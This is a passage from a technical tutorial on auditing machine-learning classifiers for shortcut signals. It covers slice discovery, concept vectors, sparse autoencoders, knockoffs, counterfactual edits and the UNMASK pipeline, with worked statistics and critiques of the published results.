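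Mislabelled groups are also an imperfect stand-in for an unintended signal, since the classifier learned the wrong answer for those images directly from the training labels. The cases in DOMINO's benchmark with a correlated attribute are closer to what an auditor is looking for. On those cases, a baseline that only sorted the images by label and prediction did better than DOMINO's clustering step.

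The tag-only horse classifier from earlier suggests why, since all its errors are either untagged horses or tagged pictures of other things. Separating the missed horses from the images wrongly classified as horses recovers both groups perfectly, so clustering adds nothing. An auditor should therefore look through these two lists of errors before running anything more elaborate.

With trained classifiers, CLIP embeddings generally gave much better slices than the classifier's own activations, but the gap was much smaller for correlated attributes. Eyuboglu and colleagues reason that a classifier that relies on an attribute will probably represent it in its activations.

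### What people conclude from a slice

Once a method has produced a slice, someone still has to work out what its images have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people get this right. The study used a network trained to detect objects in COCO photographs, with no planted weakness, and 60 slices covering five classes of object. DOMINO, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked random errors each supplied 20 slices. Fifteen students with some knowledge of machine learning looked at 12 slices each, so that three students saw every slice. For each slice, they described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly.

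This gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers checked each one by searching the class for up to 40 photographs that fitted the description, and found at least 15 for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the class.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
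|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only DOMINO's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The result reverses the ranking in Plumb and colleagues' benchmark, so a method's success at finding planted groups may be a poor guide to how much it helps a person.

Johnson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between the number of a slice's images that fit a description and whether the hypothesis was correct. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, about the same as the 61% for all the hypotheses based on DOMINO or PlaneSpot. These results did not support the assumption, made in many earlier evaluations, that a slice is informative if one description fits most of its images.

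The likely reason is that these algorithms select for errors. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. An algorithm could return the other 10% as a slice, and "zebras with people" would describe every image in it. The auditor might conclude that the model always fails on such pictures, when it usually succeeds. The auditor can avoid this mistake by collecting images that fit the description, whether or not the model got them right, and measuring accuracy on those.

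Readers also described the same slice differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 slices from DOMINO and PlaneSpot, and all three descriptions differed for 30% of them. Showing each slice to several people and testing all of their hypotheses is probably worthwhile.

Even a correct hypothesis only identifies where the errors occur, not why. For example, a model that does badly on stop signs in snow might rely on the colour of the road, or the snow might just make the signs hard to see.

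### When there are no errors to cluster

Slice discovery requires an evaluation set with examples where the signal and the label disagree. If 95% of 500 horses have a tag, the tag-only classifier misses 25. If 99% have one, it misses 5, which is too few to fill a slice of ten. An ordinary classifier's other errors could also easily hide those 5. If every horse has a tag and nothing else does, the tag-only classifier makes no errors to search.

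The method therefore works worst when the association is strongest, which is also when training most favors learning the signal. Eyuboglu and colleagues build this limit into their definition of the problem by assuming that the classifier does worse on the groups to be found and that the evaluation data come from the same distribution as the training data. Their test cases used correlations between 0.2 and 0.8, below the 0.9 correlation between tags and horses in the 95% example. They also warn that tools like theirs could give practitioners a false sense of security.

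Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a dataset from 2,066 bird pictures, with every waterbird on a water background and every landbird on a land background. They tested an ordinarily trained network on birds shown against both backgrounds, and its accuracy was only 52% on the group where it did worst. An evaluation set with the original pairing would contain no waterbirds on land, so analyzing errors on it could not have revealed the problem.

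A search of the model's internal activations doesn't have this limit, because the model has to represent the background whether or not it makes mistakes.

### Concept activation vectors

If the auditor can name a suspected signal, one way to look for it inside a network is a *concept activation vector*, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). The auditor collects some images that contain the concept, such as a tag, and some that don't, and records the network's activations for both at one layer. A linear classifier trained to separate the two sets gives a direction v, which points from "no tag" towards "tag". The sensitivity of a class to the concept, for one image, is

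$$S(x) = \nabla s(z) \cdot v$$

Here z is the image's activations and s(z) is the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. S(x) is positive if moving the activations a small step towards "tag" would raise the score. The usual summary is the share of the class's images with a positive S(x). Kim and colleagues also repeat the procedure with random images in place of the concept images, to see what shares arise by chance.

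The gradient makes this more informative than an ordinary probe, which only shows that the signal is readable. But the result depends on the images used to find v. In the shape-only horse classifier, the score equals the output of the shape unit h, so its gradient is 1 for h and 0 for the tag unit t.

A simple way to get v is to subtract the average activations of untagged images from those of tagged ones. In the original training set, 95% of tagged images and 5% of untagged images show a horse, so the difference is 1 for t and 0.9 for h. Scaled to length one, v is (0.74, 0.67), and the sensitivity is 0.67 for every image. This is a false alarm, because the classifier ignores tags. If horses are equally common in tagged and untagged images, v is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is correctly zero.

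Fel and colleagues avoided the problem by finding the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water. They then used it to train classifiers to ignore the background. Classifiers trained with the direction found by subtracting averages were about 90% accurate on the worst group, compared with about 80% for the direction from a linear classifier fitted to balanced images. The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

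Concept activation did best with informed participants in the user study described earlier, but it can't reveal a signal that nobody has thought to name.

### Surveys of ImageNet features

To find unnamed signals, researchers first asked people what each of the network's units responded to. In *Salient ImageNet* (2022), Singla and Feizi selected the units in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the prediction for each ImageNet class. They showed annotators the images that activated each unit most strongly, with the relevant area highlighted. The annotators labelled a unit as core if it responded to part of the object, and as spurious if it responded to something that merely tends to appear with the object, such as fingers in pictures of plasters. These labels carried over well to many more images that nobody had inspected, and several popular ImageNet classifiers depended heavily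 on spurious features.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), searched combinations of units instead of single ones and added a stricter check. They collected photographs that contained the suspected feature but not the object, and found that classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders as hummingbirds. This check matters because an annotator who marks a unit as spurious has judged only what the unit responds to, not whether that response is enough to change the prediction.

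### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the activations of a larger one as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give two common versions. The first minimises

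$$\lVert \hat z - z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert u \rVert_1$$

The vector z again holds the original activations, u holds the values of the features, and ẑ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of z from u. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values of the features, so it favours using few of them, and λ sets how strongly. The other version drops the second term and simply keeps the K largest feature values:

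$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(z - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})\big), \qquad \hat z = W_{dec}\,u + b_{dec}$$

The W matrices and b vectors are the weights the autoencoder learns, and ReLU turns negative values into zeros.

Suppose the original network has two units and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An image with activations (3, 4) can be reconstructed perfectly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first reconstruction and 5λ for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder to use the third feature alone. If that direction corresponds to "saddle", the auditor has a feature that neither unit would have revealed.

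Researchers don't have to choose concepts before training the autoencoder, but they do need descriptions of the features it learns. There may be tens of thousands of features, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. It compares inputs on which a feature is high with inputs on which it is low and proposes a description. To test the description, researchers have a language model use it to label further examples, then compare these labels with the feature's actual values.

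### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, and that this explains why they have done badly in several large evaluations. In one evaluation, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations. In another, by Wu and colleagues, four simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better than an autoencoder at detecting a set of 500 concepts. In both studies the researchers had chosen the concepts beforehand. An autoencoder is at a disadvantage in such tests because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations and usually contains less.

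As an example of finding unknown concepts, Peng and colleagues cite a study that predicted how much attention news headlines would get. Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the headlines' embeddings, kept the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting. A similar analysis of human preference data, which developers use to train chatbots, found that annotators often preferred toxic responses. An auditor could apply the procedure to a classifier by looking for features that predict the classifier's output instead of engagement.

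An auditor who already suspects that the model relies on the photographer's tag gains little from an autoencoder and can start editing images right away. An auditor with no suspects needs a list of possibilities, and Peng and colleagues note that errors in that list are easy to correct. Once a feature has led the auditor to suspect tags, they can label the images for tags directly and no longer need the feature.

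### Whether the features reproduce

This argument covers features that turn out to be wrong, but not those the autoencoder never finds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. A signal could therefore appear in one run and be missing from another.

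Ghosh and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of training data. They trained autoencoders on the activations of language models for 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (words or parts of words), and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. An autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for using it in the reconstruction. A feature counted as reproduced if both sets pointed to the same counterpart in the reference, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each case. For the Gemma-2-2B language model, the shares were:

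| Training tokens | Reproduced, TopK-type autoencoder | Reproduced, autoencoder with a sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The reconstructions were close to the reference's even with little data, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found stable features. Moderately similar features can also represent unrelated things. One feature described as "words related to medical topics" was matched to a feature for mathematical expressions and code, with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6.

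The threshold of 0.7 is strict, and the features could differ individually while covering much the same information. In the example above, an autoencoder that never learned the "saddle" direction could still reconstruct every saddle image from the other two directions. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features carry little information for reconstruction or prediction and tend to fall in groups that do reproduce as a whole. This is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because a tag that appears in 1% of images contributes little to the average reconstruction but could decide the output whenever it is present.

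Autoencoders seem worth using to propose candidates, as long as nobody treats a missing feature as evidence that the model lacks the signal. Training several from different starting points and pooling their candidates should reduce misses, but it also leaves more candidates to check.

### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from the earlier stage of the audit limits chance findings, but testing features one at a time creates a further problem. Autoencoder features often correlate with one another, so a feature can appear to predict the label only because it accompanies another that does. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses both problems with *knockoffs*, which are artificial copies of the features. The test has four steps:

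1. Generate a knockoff for every feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but gives no information about the label beyond what the real features already give.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the real features and all the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature j, compute W_j, the size of its weight in that model minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
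4. Keep the features whose W_j is at least τ, the smallest threshold that satisfies the condition below.

$$\frac{1 + N_{\text{lose}}(t)}{N_{\text{win}}(t)} \le q$$

Here t is the threshold being tested, N_win(t) is the number of features that beat their knockoffs by at least t, and N_lose(t) is the number that lose by at least t. The auditor chooses q, the average share of false discoveries to accept. The condition works because a useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so N_lose(t) is a fair estimate of how many useless features win by at least t.

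Suppose ten features have W values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05, and q is 0.2. At t = 0.4, six features have W values of at least 0.4 and none has a value of −0.4 or lower, so the ratio is (1 + 0)/6, or 0.17, which is below q. At t = 0.3, one feature has a value of −0.3 or lower, and the ratio rises to (1 + 1)/6, or 0.33. The ratio is also above 0.2 at every lower threshold, so the auditor keeps the first six features.

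Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, he tested the 512 with the highest average activation. At q = 0.1, the procedure kept 129 of them. He concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but this is too strong, since a feature can carry real information and still miss the threshold.

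The guarantee also depends on generating the knockoffs correctly. Enkhbayar modelled the features with a normal distribution, which is a doubtful fit for features that are zero most of the time. Restricting the test to the most active features would probably exclude a rare signal, such as a tag on 1% of images. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the test at q = 0.1 returns either no features or at least ten. If a single feature encodes the tag and no others predict the label, the test will return nothing.

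A feature that knockoffs identify as "real" is associated with the label, but the model may not rely on it. Replacing the label with the model's output would bring the test closer to measuring reliance, though it would still measure an association. Knockoffs can shorten the list of candidates, but someone still has to decide which are unintended.

### Language models as judges of candidates

Recent work gives part of that decision to language models. *Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) presents SpurLens, which audits models that answer questions about images. GPT-4 proposes things that often appear with an object, an object detector finds images with and without them, and the researchers compare the model's performance on the two sets without examining its activations. Models recognised objects less well when the accompanying cues were absent. Cues also made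 models report absent objects more often, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. SpurLens can only find cues that GPT-4 proposes and the detector can recognise.

Fel and colleagues started from internal features instead. They took 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. A slice discovery algorithm could not have detected reliance on drains in this data, because that reliance would cause no errors. They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on the activations of RAD-DINO, a network for X-ray images, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two diagnoses. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then scored each feature from 0 to 10 without seeing drain labels.

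When they asked the model whether a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, 24 features scored at least 8. When they asked more broadly about medical equipment or anything else that wasn't evidence of a collapsed lung, 38 did. Those 38 included features for chest drains, heart monitor leads, text printed on the scan and the black strip at the edge of the image. The broader question mentioned medical equipment, which pointed the model towards the drains and leads, so finding those is less impressive than finding the text and the black strip.

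To test whether the features were useful, the researchers trained classifiers to ignore the signals the features represented. An ordinary classifier trained on the 1,152 scans was 33% accurate on its worst group, such as collapsed lungs without a drain. The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56%. Several of the classifiers trained with the language model's chosen features did at least as well, so the features must have captured much of what was misleading the ordinary classifier.

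The result is promising, but two steps of the process used drain labels. The researchers turned the chosen features into directions using 600 scans balanced by diagnosis and drain, and they selected the settings on a validation set with drain labels. The test set had 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

The experiment also tested the chosen features together, so it doesn't show how many of the 38 the ordinary classifier relied on. Some may have been false alarms, since the researchers had picked the original 120 by their association with the diagnosis. A language model can also only recognise an artefact that looks like one, so it might not flag a feature that responded to the faint traces of resizing classifiers can use to tell web datasets apart.

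## Changing one signal at a time to confirm reliance

Attribution maps, slices and internal features can lead an auditor to suspect that a model relies on an unintended signal. To test a suspicion, the auditor makes a *counterfactual edit*, a copy of an input with one signal changed and the same correct label, and checks whether the model's output changes. Cutting the horse tag out of one photograph and pasting it onto another was an informal version of this test. A reliable result needs more pairs of original and edited inputs, a measure of uncertainty and a check on the edits.

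### A test with ten pairs

Suppose an auditor paints over the tag in ten horse photographs and records the model's probability of "horse", in percent, before and after:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tag | 92 | 88 | 95 | 81 | 90 | 77 | 85 | 93 | 70 | 89 |
| Without tag | 80 | 85 | 75 | 73 | 92 | 62 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 78 |
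| Shift | −12 | −3 | −20 | −8 | +2 | −15 | −5 | −18 | −10 | −11 |

The shifts add up to −100, so the mean paired shift is −10 points. Their standard deviation s is 6.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = -10 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{6.8}{\sqrt{10}} = -10 \pm 4.9$$

The multiplier 2.26 comes from the t distribution for ten pairs. The interval runs from −14.9 to −5.1 and excludes zero, with a p-value of about 0.001. If the auditor compared the two rows as separate samples, the interval would widen, running from −18.3 to −1.7, because differences between the photographs would count as noise.

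The t-test assumes roughly normal shifts, which is hard to check with ten pairs. A randomisation test doesn't need this assumption. If the tag made no difference, each shift would be as likely to be positive as negative. Only 4 of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs give a mean at least 10 points from zero, so the p-value is 0.004. Both tests need independent pairs, so ten edits of one photograph shouldn't count as ten pairs.

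Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out in the mean, and a mean of −10 could come from a 100-point drop on one photograph in ten and no change on the rest. It therefore helps to look at the individual values and count how many predictions change.

### Adding or removing, and by what means

Removing a signal tests whether the model's current outputs depend on it, and adding it tests whether it can cause new errors. These tests can give different results. For example, a classifier might output "horse" whenever it finds either a tag or a riding hurdle. If every tagged photograph also shows a hurdle, removing the tags won't change its outputs, but pasting a tag onto a picture of a car will make it output "horse". An auditor should run both tests where possible.

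Editing by rule is the most exact method when the signal has a fixed form. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses mathematics problems that contain a sentence of opinion, which a program can replace or delete without changing the rest. Its other texts need a language model to rewrite them. The researchers instruct this model to change nothing but the signal, leaving even awkward phrasing alone, and allow it to report that an edit is infeasible. A second model judges each rewrite, and the researchers discard any that still fail after one correction. Discarding bad edits is sensible, but the remaining pairs then come from inputs where the signal was easy to separate from the content, and the model being tested may behave differently on the others.

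Editing by hand gives the most control and the fewest pairs. It's a good way to check a sample of the automatic edits.

### What size of shift counts

As with odds ratios, statistical significance isn't enough in a large sample, so the auditor should choose a minimum effect size before running the test. Ravuru and Srivastava require an effect of at least 3 percentage points and a p-value below 0.01. These thresholds are conventions, and a detector that screens millions of people might need a smaller minimum effect size.

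Probabilities also compress changes near 0 and 1. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is less than one percentage point, but the odds fall by a factor of about ten, from 999:1 to 99:1. Comparing the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, reveals such changes.

The confidence interval matters just as much when no shift appears. With a limit of 3 points, the auditor should clear a model only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. An interval from −12 to +2 neither confirms reliance nor rules it out, so the auditor needs more pairs.

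### UNMASK on sentence pairs

UNMASK, the pipeline of Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the work from the first list of candidates to the final test:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of 40 examples without their labels. It proposes up to five surface patterns for each batch, and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against its description, and GPT-4o rewrites code that fails.
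3. The program runs every pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps those associated with a label, using the odds ratios, false-discovery control and held-out replication described earlier.
4. For each remaining pattern, GPT-4o edits examples to remove it. The code from the first step checks that the pattern has gone. Qwen3-32B independently labels the edited text, without seeing what the label should be, to check that the correct answer is unchanged. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
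5. The classifier runs on both versions, and a paired t-test decides whether it uses the pattern.

On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after repairs and the removal of duplicates. The statistical stage then returned ten. Ten was a limit set in advance, so the number says nothing about how many associations MNLI contains. The results were:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean shift (points) | Confirmed for |
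|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both models |
| Sentences share over half their words | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both models |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both models |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both models |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both models |
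| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both models |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
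| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The shifts appear to be for BERT, averaged over three training runs. Many of the ten patterns are similar. Three are versions of word overlap and six involve negation or absolute words, so "9 of 10" means roughly that BERT uses word overlap, negation and length.

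Before making any edits, the pipeline ran a screen that took less work. It tested whether the classifier still chose the pattern's label unusually often on examples where that label was wrong. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers, so the screen did not narrow the list, although the edits later failed to confirm four of the patterns for RoBERTa.

### The pattern with an odds ratio of ten

A strong association does not guarantee reliance, but the last row of the table, which Ravuru and Srivastava present as evidence of this, is a weak example. The mean shift of −7.4 points is larger than two shifts that counted as confirmed. It missed the significance threshold because there were only 27 pairs, and the 95% interval for BERT runs from roughly −17 to +2 points. With so few pairs, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size at a threshold of 0.05, and only about 15% at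 the study's threshold of 0.01. About 120 pairs would have raised the chance to 80%. The pattern appears in about 1% of contradictions, so all of MNLI should contain well over a thousand examples.

The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence for the same principle. On the same edited pairs, BERT's probabilities fell by 7 to 10 points for three patterns, while RoBERTa's changed by less than 3.

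### Whether the edits kept the correct label

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 had kept the correct label (49 of 50 for online comments and 45 of 50 for sentence pairs). The five sentence-pair failures were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely", and all of them would pass under a more permissive standard.

Even a few such failures could push the result towards a false alarm. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect model should assign less probability to "contradiction". If 10% of the edits did this and each lowered a perfect model's probability by 60 points, the mean shift would be −6 points without any reliance, which is close to some of the shifts in the table. Softening "never" to "rarely" probably has a smaller effect than that. RoBERTa's small shifts also make label errors an unlikely explanation for the three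 patterns that only BERT used. This reasoning doesn't apply to the negation pattern, which both models used.

An edit can also remove too little. In one MNLI example, the premise is that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis is that "neither" Hindu "nor" Buddhist temples may, because "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o rewrote the hypothesis so that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The code detects negation from a fixed list of words that includes "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the negation as removed. If BERT treats "cannot" like "can't", this edit understates its reliance on negation. The reviewer judged removal correct in 98 of the 100 edits, but that judgement depends on whether the signal is defined as the word list or as negation in general.

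### Sentiment, toxicity and preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The statistics returned ten patterns for each, nearly all of them lists of words such as "excellent" or "stupid". Thirteen of the twenty had enough examples to test, and BERT used none of them. The average shifts were 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

The small shifts suggest that BERT responds to sentiment however the reviewer expresses it, as its designers would want. They don't show that BERT ignores the word "excellent", because the edits had to keep the review positive, which meant that other positive wording had to remain or replace it. The result is some evidence that the procedure doesn't raise false alarms on legitimate words, but it comes from one architecture and one training run. IMDB reviews also average 231 words, so removing one or two might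 change little anyway.

The opposite happened on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Removing any one of the ten patterns lowered the probability that BERT and RoBERTa assigned to "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. Six of the patterns included words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and removing these lowered it by more than 40 points. The largest drop came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". This drop is harder to call a fault, since a comment may well be less toxic without its insults even if its correct label stays the same.

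The discovery stages also ran on RewardBench2, a benchmark for *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Each example has an answer that should score well and one that should not. On safety questions, answers with apologetic language were preferred far more often (odds ratio 25.5). In a set that tests whether answers stay on topic, answers of more than 300 words were rejected more often (odds ratio 6.39). In a set with several acceptable answers, even the names of the Hogwarts houses from Harry Potter predicted preference. In a set about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates passed.

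These are only associations, because no reward model was tested. A refusal may also be the right answer to a dangerous request. The next step would be to edit the length or the apology in an answer and check whether a reward model's score changes.

### Letting a generative model choose the edit

In the tests above, the auditor chooses a signal and observes the output. A visual *counterfactual explanation* starts with the output instead. A generative model searches for the smallest realistic change to an image that would flip the classifier's prediction. Seeing that change can reveal signals that weren't on the auditor's list.

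In Delzer and Bender's smile classifier example, the method should alter the mouth to turn a "not smiling" face into a "smiling" one. In one case it made the watermark bolder and left the expression unchanged, and the prediction still flipped. They add that the change must be meaningful to a person. Tiny alterations to many pixels can flip almost any image classifier without showing which concept it uses.

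*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) tested a suspected signal in real life as well as in edited images. Its method edits images with a *diffusion model*, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Many of the edits that turned "young" faces into "old" ones added a frown. The researchers then made this change in real life and it changed the classifier's prediction, so traces of image editing could not explain the result. The demonstration doesn't measure how often the change works, but staging a few photographs is an easy check when a person can put on, take off or act out the signal.

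Newer methods give more control over the edit. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build a layer of named concepts into the generator, so a user can switch one on or off. Their method preserves correlations between features, which helps realism but could be a drawback for an audit. If tags and horses tend to appear together in the generator's training data, switching on the tag might also make the animal look more like a horse.

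*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2025) traces one source of unwanted changes to the setting that controls how strongly a diffusion model follows its instructions. The usual method applies one strength to every attribute, so strengthening the intended change also exaggerates attributes that should have stayed the same. The paper's method sets the strength separately for each attribute.

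*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) instead penalises any change in features that it identifies as spurious. An auditor looking for unintended signals should avoid this penalty, because it would stop the generator from making the watermark bolder and so hide the model's reliance on it.

### Feature-aware test generation

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, search for influential features systematically. Their tool, Detect, uses StyleGAN, an image generator with about 9,000 internal channels, many of which control a single visible attribute such as eyebrow height or lighting. For each generated image, Detect works as follows:

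1. Use gradients to estimate which channels most affect the classifier's score, and keep a small number from each layer of the generator.
2. Change one of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the score, and generate the image again.
3. Record the channel as influential if the logit falls by more than 40%.
4. Show a vision-language model the original, the edited image and a map of the difference, and ask whether the attribute the classifier should detect has changed. A majority vote over several images decides whether the channel is relevant or spurious.

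The main test compared two classifiers that detect eyeglasses. ResNet50, a convolutional network, had all its layers trained on the task, and SWAG, a transformer, had only its final layers trained on it. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 99.7% and 99.2%. Among the influential channels, 65% were relevant for ResNet50 and 41% for SWAG. The spurious channels for ResNet50 included eyebrow height and clothing, while those for SWAG were mostly broader properties such as face width and exposure.

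Chen and colleagues also ran their own implementation of SpRAy on this task. Its maps concentrated on the area around the glasses and formed no clear clusters. A map can't separate a response to the glasses from a response to the eyebrows just above them, but editing only one of the two can.

The percentages count channels but don't measure how much each one matters. They also depend on the size of the change and on the 40% threshold. The relevant and spurious channels add up to 104 for ResNet50 and 95 for SWAG, although the same table lists only 94 and 60 selected channels. Some channels may have received both labels, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

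Channels aren't perfectly separate either. StyleGAN's channels score 0.75 on a measure of how cleanly they separate attributes, better than the 0.54 for the space earlier test generators used. When an edit clearly changed the glasses and slightly changed the eyebrows, the researchers counted the channel as relevant. This rule prevents some false alarms, but it could miss a classifier that was responding to the eyebrows.

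Detect can only vary features its generator has learned to produce. A generator trained on clean portraits has no channel for a hospital tag, so the search would never test one. Without access to the classifier's gradients, the screening also took about 140 seconds per image instead of 6, and the channels it found were less influential.

### Spoofed speech and domain shift

A model can also do badly on edited or new data because the data are harder, not because it relied on an unintended signal. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, try to separate these explanations for detectors of synthetic speech. They divide the properties of a recording into three kinds:

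- **Intrinsic traces (Z)** come from the process that synthesises the voice, and a detector should use them.
- **Pipeline choices (C_d)**, such as the length of silence before the first word, happen to differ between real and synthetic recordings in a dataset.
- **Channel effects (C_i)**, such as telephone compression, affect both classes.

A change in channel effects is ordinary *domain shift*, and it can degrade a detector that learned the right features. The detector has learned a shortcut if two conditions hold:

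$$C_d \not\perp S \;\big|\; \text{training data}, \qquad \hat Z \not\perp C_d \;\big|\; Z$$

S is the true class and Ẑ is the detector's internal representation. The symbol means "is not independent of". In words, the pipeline choice predicts the class in the training data, and the representation still varies with that choice even when the intrinsic traces are held fixed.

To test the second condition, the researchers added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of recordings, leaving the speech unchanged. They compared detectors trained with a standard method of distorting audio to detectors whose training included trimming silence. They measured the relative increase in *detection cost*, which combines missed spoofs with rejected genuine speakers.

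For noise at the start of spoofed recordings, the standard detector's cost rose by 66 times its original value and the trimmed detector's by 0.42 times. The comparison looks overwhelming partly because the standard detector started so close to zero. The last two columns below convert the published ratios back into costs:

| Detector and test data | Original cost | Relative increase | Cost after padding | Absolute increase |
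|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2019 recordings | 0.004 | 65.95 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Trimmed, 2019 recordings | 0.203 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Standard, 2021 recordings | 0.302 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Trimmed, 2021 recordings | 0.442 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

On the 2019 recordings, the standard detector still loses more, but about three times as much, not 150 times. The table also weakens the paper's explanation for the drop from 66 to 0.67. Rubio and colleagues attribute it to the 2021 dataset, whose makers had removed the silence before genuine speech, but in absolute terms the increase fell only from 0.26 to 0.20. The clearest evidence for the silence shortcut comes from padding both classes. On the 2019 recordings, this raised the standard detector's cost by about as much as before and slightly lowered the trimmed detector's.

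Training a standard detector on a second dataset as well did not solve the problem. That dataset had the same differences in silence, and the detector still had a relative increase of 18.8.

By contrast, telephone compression with one common codec raised the cost by 81% for the standard detector and 68% for the trimmed one. The researchers interpret similar increases across detectors as a sign of domain shift. This is a reasonable clue, but two detectors that shared a shortcut would also show similar increases, so it's still necessary to check whether compression predicts the class in the training data.

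Removing all sound below 2 kHz made every detector perform much worse, but this isn't good evidence of a shortcut, because low frequencies carry much of the evidence a detector should use. An edit can show reliance on an unintended signal only if it leaves the intended evidence intact.

### Controls for faulty edits

An edit meant to change one signal can also change other properties of the input. Removing a tag from a picture, for example, might also darken the corner or crop a hoof. The auditor should measure the other candidate signals before and after the edit, by program where possible, and have people label a sample without knowing which version they are seeing. The auditor should check each signal separately, because a signal whose edits often change the label can go unnoticed in a pooled figure such as 94 out of 100.

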